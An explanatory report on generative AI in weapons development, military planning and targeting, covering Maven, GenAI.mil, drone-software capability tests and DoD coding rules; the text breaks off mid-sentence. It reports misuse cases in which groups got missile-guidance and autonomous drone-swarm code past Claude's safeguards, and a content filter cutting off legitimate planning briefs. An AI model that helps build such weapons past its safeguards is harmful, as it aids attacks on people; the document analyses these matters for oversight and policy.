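# Generative AI in weapons development, military planning and uncrewed systems: reliability, human oversight and governing principles

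## What are generative models, and where do they sit in a military decision?

Generative models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI models that produce text, images, code or plans in response to an input. Armed forces now use them, or propose to use them, to help design and test weapons, plan operations, suggest targets and direct drones. Most of the public evidence is American. The US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) offers commercial models to its whole workforce, and auditors, courts and a specialist press follow how they are used.

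The department's own definition of AI is much wider. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the department defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. A lot of older military software fits that definition, and most of it is not generative.

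### From image classifiers to generative models

The AI that militaries have fielded for years mostly sorts data into categories. Engineers train an image classifier, for example, on many thousands of pictures that people have labelled (truck, tank, building). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its labels match the human labels. Given a new picture, the model returns a score for each label, perhaps 0.91 for "truck" and 0.06 for "tank". A detector does the same and also draws a box around the object. Maven, a flagship project the department started in 2017, applies this kind of software to imagery and video, and GAO describes the benefit as pointing analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

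A large language model (LLM) is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text, and it does a different job. Given the words so far, it predicts what comes next. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Writing t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole reply is

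P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

A model writes a two-page summary by repeating this step a thousand times or more. Nothing in the product checks the text against the world. Further training and putting the right documents into the prompt both make true sentences more likely, but the model can still produce false ones that are just as fluent. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, calls the output of these models "convincing but not always correct".

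A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, which limits the mistakes it can make. It may label a bus as a missile launcher, but testers can run it on ten thousand pictures whose contents they know and count the misses and false alarms. A generative model can make up an intelligence report, and because there is no fixed list of possible outputs, testers can't simply count wrong labels. But the same model can translate an intercepted message, summarize a hundred pages, draft an order and write computer code without new training for each job.

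Some generative models are multimodal, meaning they take in images or video as well as text, so an analyst can give one two aerial photographs and ask what has changed between them. The model answers in a paragraph, which is more useful than a box drawn around an object with a confidence score, but harder to check because it may mix what is visible with what is only likely. An AI agent is a generative model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The model outputs a command, such as a database search. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the process repeats until the task is finished. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input to every later step, and depending on the tools, the end product may be an action instead of a document.

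### One suspected depot

Armed forces plan strikes through a targeting cycle, which runs from setting an aim, through finding and checking targets, to striking and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this cycle into six phases in the student guide for their targeting school. An invented case illustrates each phase. An army is trying to hold a river line under heavy artillery fire, and its staff suspects that the enemy keeps shells in four warehouses beside a rail siding on the edge of a small town.

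Phase 1 sets the end state and the commander's objectives. Here, the commander wants the shelling cut sharply within a week. An LLM could turn a long set of orders from higher headquarters into a draft list of objectives, or flag orders that conflict. The commander must decide whether the aim is worth the ammunition, the risk to aircrew and the danger to the town.

The models have the most uses in phase 2, target development and prioritisation. A classifier counts trucks in drone video of a depot and finds that they arrive at night. A multimodal model compares photographs from different months. An LLM condenses forty reports (intercepts, a prisoner's statement, rail timetables) into one line: the warehouses have held ammunition since spring. Suppose the summary omits an eight-month-old report that a food charity was renting the fourth warehouse. Every word of the summary may still be true,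 but an analyst who hasn't opened the forty reports can't see what is missing, and still has to decide whether the evidence makes each building a military target. The model may also rank the depot against sixty other candidates. That ranking determines which sites people examine first and, in a busy week, which ones they examine at all.

In Phase 3, capabilities analysis, the staff matches weapons to the target, which is called weaponeering. Ordinary calculation software can estimate what will break the roof and how far fragments will fly. An agent could collect the inputs, run those calculations for a dozen munitions and set out the options. People decide how much damage is enough and whether to accept the estimate of civilian harm. Because the charity is missing, that estimate starts from the wrong number of people in the buildings.

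The commander's decision and the assignment of forces come in Phase 4. A model could draft several candidate plans, called courses of action, such as bombing the warehouses at night, shelling only the rail siding, or watching for two more days. The commander chooses one or rejects them all, and must judge, usually with a legal adviser at hand, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

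Phase 5 covers mission planning and execution. Much of it is paperwork under time pressure, and software can write and send the correctly formatted orders. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) put the lead time for planned US air sorties at 72 hours and argue that AI tools could shorten it greatly. A depot can empty in that time, so faster planning could mean a strike based on fresher information, but it also leaves less time for somebody to go back to the forty reports. Whatever the pace, people have to confirm that the target is still what it was and be able to call off the strike.

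Phase 6, the last, is assessment. A multimodal model compares images from before and after the strike and drafts a damage report. The staff must decide whether the shelling has decreased, whether anyone was in the fourth warehouse, and whether to strike again, and a wrong answer restarts the cycle.

### Decision support, targeting-adjacent work and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. The platform the depot staff used is one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define such systems by six functions: they take in data of all kinds, generate insights for particular users, let those users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge across units, and connect directly to existing systems. Only some of these functions require a generative model.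 A real platform combines databases, classifiers and an LLM behind the same screen, so a report that "AI" helped with a strike doesn't identify which of them was used. Besides the American Maven Smart System, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and Chinese experiments.

Targeting-adjacent work is any task that shapes a strike without ordering it, such as summarising intelligence, ranking targets or matching weapons to them. Staff officers did this work by hand long before they had software to help. In the depot case, the mention of the charity's warehouse was lost during this work, two phases before the commander made a decision.

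This bears on the Israeli military's defence of its use of AI. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, states that the military uses its AI systems only for intelligence gathering, early in the targeting process, and that people corroborate the findings and legal advisers review them later. If units follow those procedures, people have several chances to catch a false claim. An omission is harder to catch because the later reviewers may be working from the same file. The article describes the rules, not observations of how units act when they are busy.

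An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, though US policy has its own legal definition. Nothing in the depot story qualifies so far, since even a missile that steers itself to the warehouse is flying to a place the commander chose. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, would qualify if the commander sent it to hit any ammunition truck its software recognises on the depot road in the next six hours, because no person would pick the particular truck. Such weapons don't need generative models and existed before them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defences, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Both ran on expert systems, an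 early form of AI built largely from hand-written rules.

Public debate has concentrated on the weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has had comparatively little attention. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compares the weapons with decision-support systems by function, by their effect on the decision to use force and by how much of the targeting cycle they cover. In the depot example, the loitering munition acts only in Phase 5, while the decision-support system is involved in all six phases.

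### The vocabulary of human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so an officer would confirm every truck before the munition dived. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, but the strike goes ahead if they do nothing.

Many states and campaigners favour a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which requires that people understand a use of force and be able to direct it. An officer who has the one-line summary of the depot and ten seconds to press an approve button is in the loop, but it is doubtful that the officer has meaningful control.

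The doubt comes largely from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, warns that using decision support to speed up the targeting cycle can encourage people to rely on unverified output. A University of Southern Denmark report, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, similarly warns that people assumed to be the ultimate decision-makers may keep that role formally while doing too little critical thinking to fill it. Commanders tend to stress the formal role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." That can be accurate without establishing what information those humans had.

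### How widely the US military uses these models

According to GAO, the Department of Defense reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. The figure covers all types of AI, from automatic target recognition to agents. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so a form-filling assistant and a target recogniser could each count as one. The total gives some idea of how broadly the department uses AI, but not of how much of that AI is generative.

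In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a web platform, to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered a government version of Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the department disagreed about which uses the contract should forbid. Users can chat with a model and upload files for it to draw on. CDO Magazine (2026), citing the department's figures, reported that by May 2026 they had uploaded over 6.9 million documents and sent more than 57 million prompts. The Air Force's Personnel Center presented the three models as a chance to get a first, second and third opinion. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among three analysts who worked separately, because models trained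 on much of the same text may well make the same mistakes.

The user count rose from 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026) to 1.7 million by the start of September (Fortune, 2026). According to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026), James Mazol, a senior research official, repeated the 1.7 million figure on 22 September and said that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. Mazol also recalled that the department had only about 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began.

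Within two days, Graham (2026) reported a conflicting figure in the headline *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count of people can't exceed the count of everyone who has ever logged in, so either one number was out of date or the two measured different things. An outdated total is the likelier explanation, because Mazol's figure hadn't changed since the new models arrived three weeks earlier.

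By June the Department of Defense was counting hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, though that tally probably includes some very simple tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September one official complained of being unable to build agents there or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. The official also said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems.

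GenAI.mil handles data only up to the sensitive unclassified level, and much of its use is office work such as planning papers, policy, logistics and travel forms. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence about the use of generative AI in targeting. Commercial models run separately on classified systems, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and targeting platform. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper. The office that runs it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office this autumn. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website no longer lists anyone below the top two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. Mazol has said that the department will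 deploy the most capable commercial models across its secret and top-secret networks and in its special access programmes.

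## How are generative models used to design and test weapons?

Generative models now help engineers design, program and test weapons, though to very different degrees. Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories use them for engineering analysis, and the US Air Force uses one to draft test plans. Their use in analysing test results is being trialled. The Department of Defense has asked companies for AI coding tools and has written rules for the code these tools generate. Based on the public record, using generative models to create test scenarios or synthetic sensor data is still mostly a proposal.

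### Engineering analysis at the nuclear laboratories

Since 2025, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has run o3, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, moved Venado to a classified network that year and lists the ageing of plutonium as one subject of research on the machine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado under an agreement OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos reported that use of the models had increased.

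Joshua Keating, who visited in January for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), learned that staff query the model from their desktops, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing there, was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

Venado also runs physics simulations, which are separate from the language model. They replace explosive nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992 after conducting more than 1,000. Grider told Vox that the laboratory can give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". The equations in those simulations come from physicists. Researchers use AI more to suggest compounds and materials worth testing, and the head of the laboratories' parent agency has mentioned using it to read diagnostic data and improve the design of experiments.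 How much o3 contributes to any particular weapons calculation is not public.

Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described further ambitions to Vox, including a high explosive that would not react if dropped and parts that would be cheaper and safer to make. The laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) is a bid for federal money to train frontier-class models on the laboratory's own weapons testing data and speed up weapons design, experiment and production. Congress has already funded some work of this kind, giving the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to build AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

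Livermore has published more about how such work might be done. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that sets up, runs and analyses simulations of fusion experiments. Human designers instruct the system in ordinary language, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. Although the work concerns energy rather than warheads, the magazine also describes the underlying simulation code as suited to "mission-relevant" experiments, and part of Livermore's mission is the nuclear stockpile.

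### Test plans, test data and test reports

Before a test flight, engineers write a plan, a hazard analysis and a list of what they will measure. The US Air Force's AI Flight Test Assistant drafts these documents from the reference material the engineers would have used. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that more than 800 people are experimenting with it and that over 30 organisations have built their own versions of its workflows. One tester used it to generate the measures for an operational test, a job that had taken more than 20 hours. The draft was ready in under two hours and needed less than five minutes of human input at the start.

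Jordan Conner, who created the tool, says that engineers must still "review, edit, and validate everything". Cloys doesn't say how long that takes or how many mistakes they find, so the time actually saved is unknown. Some of the 20 hours presumably went on deciding what was worth measuring, and a reviewer given a fluent draft may not reconsider this.

The Air Force reached this point in small steps. Air Force Test Center's *Latest Hackathon uses AI modeling for test planning* describes an early four-day event at which about 44 people tried six open-source models on flight test material inside a closed network. In The War Zone's *Flight test boss details how China threat is rapidly changing operations*, the commander of flight testing at Edwards Air Force Base later described experiments running from test planning through to "test analysis" and "test reporting". A model that summarises test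 results could hide an odd reading as easily as the model in the depot case hid the charity. The risk therefore depends on the stage of use, and it is low when the model is tried as an experiment alongside the normal analysis.

No test range can stage every combination of fog, traffic and damaged road signs, but a generative model could render thousands of them. The nearest well-documented example of such synthetic test material involves no weapon. For Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers had a model write the social media posts of invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, then tested how well various models could work out which accounts belonged to the same person. The researchers acknowledge that the posts were repetitive and did not read quite like human ones, and they treat the scores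 as a comparison between models, not a measure of performance on real data.

### Anthropic's drone software tests

The same September 2026 study contains the most detailed public measurements of how well models write weapons software. Each model received a written brief, a simulated small drone and a fixed number of flights. It wrote the control code, tested it in flight, received the kind of records a human engineer would collect, then revised the code and tested it again. The code piloted the drone without the model's involvement, and flight conditions were randomised so that the model could not memorise them.

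Anthropic tested its own Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on three tasks. In the first, the drone had to hit a vehicle that an operator had already marked. In the second, it had to find a target and drop a weight within five metres of it. In the third, it had to reach a destination while satellite navigation was failing or giving false positions. The table gives success rates for the first two tasks.

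| Model | Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Hit a vehicle at road speed | Hits across all nine settings | Drop near a moving target | Drop near a weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 76% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 77% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 69% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 53% | almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | missed most | almost none |

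With accurate satellite signals, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still got about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination. Almost all attempts failed when the signal was falsified slowly and subtly, and no model succeeded at the hardest setting.

Small gaps in the table, such as 20% against 17%, could be luck, because the 60 launches in each setting of the vehicle task came from only five separate attempts at writing the software. The gap between 80% and 5% is too large to be luck. The rates also include early launches, when a model was still debugging its code, so the finished code may have been better than its score.

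These results don't show how the models compare with weapons engineers, because no engineers did the tasks. Anthropic writes that this kind of expertise has been scarce and expensive, which is plausible, but a score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing whether engineers would score closer to 30% or 99%. The study's only human comparison is on a separate task, working out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, while the top 0.01% of players of the geography game GeoGuessr had managed 151 km. That comparison is loose, because the players could move around in street scenes, while the models had single photographs from a different collection.

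The larger limitation is that every test took place in simulation. Anthropic accepts that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware", and its simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones. It also did not measure uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. But it argues that the scores are a lower bound because the models had no internet access and no human partner to spot their errors, and real users would have both. That seems right for the software, at least on the easier settings. It is less convincing for a whole weapon, since somebody still has to obtain the materials, build it and make it work in bad weather.

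### Users in Yemen, Russia and China

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published alongside the tests, describes six real weapons-related cases that the company shut down, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved software for weapons, and two involved procurement or intelligence gathering.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members ran several copies of the model, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

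One Chinese user built software for planning attacks on air defences and, partway through the work, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic links this user to research institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Another Chinese user had Claude write parts of the control software for an anti-torpedo system and the test matrix for checking them. In Russia, a team that Anthropic judged to be freelancers worked on a drone swarm meant to choose targets, including people, without human approval.

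Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this, and outsiders cannot check its attributions. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and other press accounts repeat the company's findings. Still, Anthropic has little to gain by inventing a rocket programme among its customers. If its account is broadly accurate, people are already getting this kind of engineering help, and the rules that the US military writes for its own programmers do not cover them. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that AI companies may be among the first to notice such work. They can do so only while the work stays on their servers, and the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

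### What the department's rules require

Senior leaders in the US military are driving demand for coding tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon seeks AI-enabled coding tools* reports that in February 2026 the Department of Defense called for commercial products it could give to all its programmers, who lacked the standard access that private firms provide. The rules followed in September, in the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026).

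The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. All model-generated code, including automated tests, must pass the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Reviewers must look for logical errors, subtle bugs, security holes and safety implications before anyone adds the code to a project. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records should help engineers trace the damage if a model turns out to have a recurring fault. However, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Code.mil's guidance for the department's developers, cautions that agents make the origin of code harder to document.

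The instruction is less specific about who the human reviewer should be. Developers and their teams stay fully accountable, which *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) takes to mean that staff could be "on the hook if things go badly". But the paragraph on AI does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer who prompted the model. At the testing stage, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports independently on operational and live-fire tests of the systems that office oversees. Programmes must also hold periodic, independent government cyber tests, however much routine checking they automate.

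The instruction exempts software paid for from research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so engineers could write most of the code for an experimental missile before the review rules apply. It also doesn't cover the nuclear laboratories, because it binds the Department of Defense and they belong to the Department of Energy.

A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that small uncrewed platforms will gain most from AI-assisted coding because they face "less onerous assurance processes". If this is right, AI will write the most code for the machines that get the lightest checks. The commentary proposes helping crewed aircraft and ships catch up by using sealed software environments, where engineers can try new programs on real data without touching the controls.

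### Tests that share the software's blind spots

Suppose that a team wants to know how often a missile's recognition software mistakes a bus for a military truck. A generative model renders 10,000 road scenes, and the software gets 1% of them wrong. But the generator learned from pictures taken in dry weather and never produces a vehicle half covered in snow. Say that such scenes make up 5% of what the missile meets in service, and that the software gets 60% of those wrong. The true error rate is

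0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 4%

or about four times what the test showed. Rendering another 100,000 scenes would measure the 1% more precisely and leave the snow exactly where it was.

Anthropic's drone results show how large such a gap can be. Opus 5 hit the bright parked vehicle on 80% of launches, but only 8% in the setting with a drab, low-contrast one. Tests with only bright vehicles would have produced a reassuring hit rate and no sign of this weakness.

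When one model writes both a weapon's software and its tests, the same misreading of the specification can appear in both, and the tests will not catch it. For example, a specification might require a weapon to abort if it drops below 150 metres, which the engineers intend as height above the ground. If the model writes both the code and the tests using height above sea level, the code will pass every test. But over a plateau 600 metres high, a weapon flying 50 metres above the ground is 650 metres above sea level, so it will not abort.

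A second copy of the model reviewing the code could easily misread the sentence in the same way. The Yemeni group relied on this kind of review, and the anti-torpedo project did the same with its test matrix. Nobody has published the cause of the failed rocket test, so the failure doesn't prove that the two copies shared an error.

Defenders of these tools can answer that weapons programmes have always had flawed tests, and that independent review and live trials exist to catch them. A reviewer who goes back to the people who wrote the specification will ask what the 150 metres is measured from, and a flight over high ground will expose the mistake even if nobody asks. In Yemen, a live firing revealed the problem. The department's instruction also calls for methods of validating models against operational data. Under it, operational testers are to accept automated test results as evidence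 once somebody has validated them, so much depends on how well that validation is done.

Plentiful and varied live trials are a good way to find errors. But live shots are expensive, and a programme may get only a few dozen. If the true error rate is 4%, there is about a 29% chance (0.96³⁰) that 30 independent trials will show no errors. If all 30 take place on a desert range, they cannot reveal a problem that occurs only in snow.

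Nuclear weapon designs are even harder to check. US engineers can detonate a new conventional explosive or shake a component until it breaks, but they have not exploded a complete nuclear weapon since 1992. They can compare a simulation with records of past tests, but this helps less the more a new design differs from those tested. A second laboratory can repeat the analysis, but Los Alamos and Livermore now have the same model on the same machine, so the two analyses may not be independent.

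## What do generative models do in operational planning and target selection?

LLMs now draft battle plans, summarize the intelligence behind them and help sort lists of possible targets. Battle plans can rarely be tried out before use, as a missile can on a range, so staffs test them through argument and wargames and discover the remaining problems once forces are moving. The US military used LLMs heavily in its 2026 air campaign against Iran, but it is not public how much of the targeting they did and how much the software around them did.

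### Turning an aim, a map and a force list into a plan

A planning staff takes the commander's aim, a map and a list of forces, and works out several ways to achieve the aim. An LLM can attempt the same job because all three inputs can be written as text. The aim takes a sentence or two. The map becomes a description of rivers, bridges and coordinates, or remains an image if the model is multimodal. The force list gives each unit a number, a type and a position. The prompt also sets the format of the answer, which the model fills in.

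*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built at the US Army Research Laboratory using two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with no extra training. The prompt included a few sentences of doctrine naming the standard forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Each plan needed a name, a summary explaining why it would work, and a command for every friendly unit. A unit could move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or go after a particular enemy unit. The user saw the plan as arrows on a map and could type corrections.

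The test battle took place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game modified so that its units stood in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The enemy was not very demanding. Its ground units defended fixed positions at the crossings, and its aircraft flew a set patrol. The score was

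10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost).

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. They compared the scores with those of a human expert, who played the battle 15 times, and of earlier AI players trained by trial and error. The best of these AI players had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT produced its plans in seconds, and its text-only version had a higher mean score than all the earlier AI players. With human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the expert's mean score.

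That last result is less impressive than it looks, because some of the improvement must come from the human's tactics. The feedback was the same two instructions every time, and the second was already most of a plan: send only the scout to one bridge, split the other ground units into two groups and march them at the enemy's two artillery units. The averages also rest on very few plans, and because the game is almost deterministic, running a plan ten times adds little to running it once.

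COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because it gave one set of orders at the start, while the expert and the earlier AI players could react throughout the battle. The scoring partly hides these losses, since losing a tank subtracts as many points as destroying an enemy unit adds, a trade that a real commander would often refuse. The score also did not count harm to civilians.

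### Faster planners and longer documents

Later systems have tried to add the missing adversary. *IFPV* (2026) describes a group of agents that drafts a plan, runs it against a simulated adversary and measures how well it performs. In the paper's own simulations, mission success was 19.4% higher with this method than when a single model wrote the plan in one step.

The US Air Force has compared AI planners with people in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the ten would not have worked, and a general on the project described the mistakes as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Software teams had only two weeks to build the tools, and the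 general expected later versions to do better.

AI tools outperformed human planners in the Air Force's third experiment, at least on the Air Force's measure. Tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of the human plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the people took about 19 minutes and the tools less than one minute.

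The comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97% is for the best of six tools, while the 48% is for the human participants generally. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the winning company had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could process them. The colonel in charge reported no hallucinations but said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action was also, by the project's count, only one of the 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan. The Air Force did not name the companies, so outsiders can't tell how much each tool relied on an LLM.

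Even with a 97% success rate, someone who knows about sensors and weather still has to check the plans that the software writes in seconds. If errors are independent, a batch of ten will contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%).

Before anyone proposes a course of action for a large operation, the staff reads the orders, intelligence and legal annexes, which run to far more than 20 pages, and works out what the problem is. American doctrine calls this step mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on it. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them deliberately incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, and another LLM graded it against a list of yes-or-no requirements, 1,257 in all. The researchers had first checked that LLM's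 grading against that of four qualified planners.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, the results depended heavily on where the answer lay:

| Where the answer lay | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| In no document, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

About 60% of the missed requirements were omissions. Fewer than 2% involved an incorrect or unsupported statement, though each brief also contained three to five mistakes from a separate list of errors the experts had anticipated, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed. Models were worst at working out what the commander still needed to know before deciding. As with the charity's warehouse in the depot case, a reader can check every sentence in a brief and still miss what was left out. Refusals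 are easier to spot. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence, across two of the ten crises.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have officers write briefs for comparison, so 62% may be better or worse than a tired staff would manage. It is still too low for a commander to treat the brief as a complete account of the file.

### What the language model does inside Maven

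The US military uses generative models for operational planning and target selection mainly within the Maven Smart System, though most of Maven is not a language model. The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which drew partly on unpublished documents from Palantir.

Maven first combines data such as drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and a person can confirm or correct the label. The detections appear on a shared map. When a user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare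 them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The LLM runs in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. That LLM has been Claude, but the department is now replacing it after a dispute over contract terms. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them, set up assistants with access to internal data and tools, or build small functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that LLMs help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. LLMs can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models.

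In a hypothetical example of this last job, vision software finds 3,000 trucks in a month of video and records each as a line of text with a time, place and vehicle type. The LLM processes only the text, not the video, and reports that convoys leave one compound every third night. If the vision software mistook buses for army trucks, the LLM's report repeats that mistake and may add a convincing account of the supposed convoys.

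A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can sift through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

Accounts differ on whether the LLM also picks targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the combined system can use the damage reports to produce a new list. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

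Both descriptions could be right, since an LLM can produce a target list by sorting sites already in a database, without creating any of the targets. But they suggest different places to look for the error when a site on the list is wrong.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, publicly gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days and said that the operation had used Maven to conduct strikes across the whole battle space. A White House accounting of 8 April, which Klare cites, listed more than 13,000 targets, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

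Others have since overstated the claim. A speaker at a CFR event described over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". Targets and strikes are counted differently, since one target may need several weapons, and Stanley's statement doesn't show that AI contributed in every case.

Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the figure of about 1,000 targets on the first day to media reports. The claim that AI found and prioritised them comes from the Washington Post, which relied on three unnamed people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop. In The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The claim had become firmer by August, when Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command had used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. "Generate"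 is probably too strong for many of them, because a military planning the first day of a war starts with sites it has been watching for years. The school in Minab, for example, was in American records long before Claude was added to Maven.

The figures are at least consistent. If US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, they averaged about 324 a day over the other 37 days. CSIS estimated, in a figure quoted by Al-Monitor, that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

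It is much harder to isolate the LLM's share. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that LLMs added a further fivefold gain. CSIS, which relays this from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, also calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system existed. This implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Multiplying through gives

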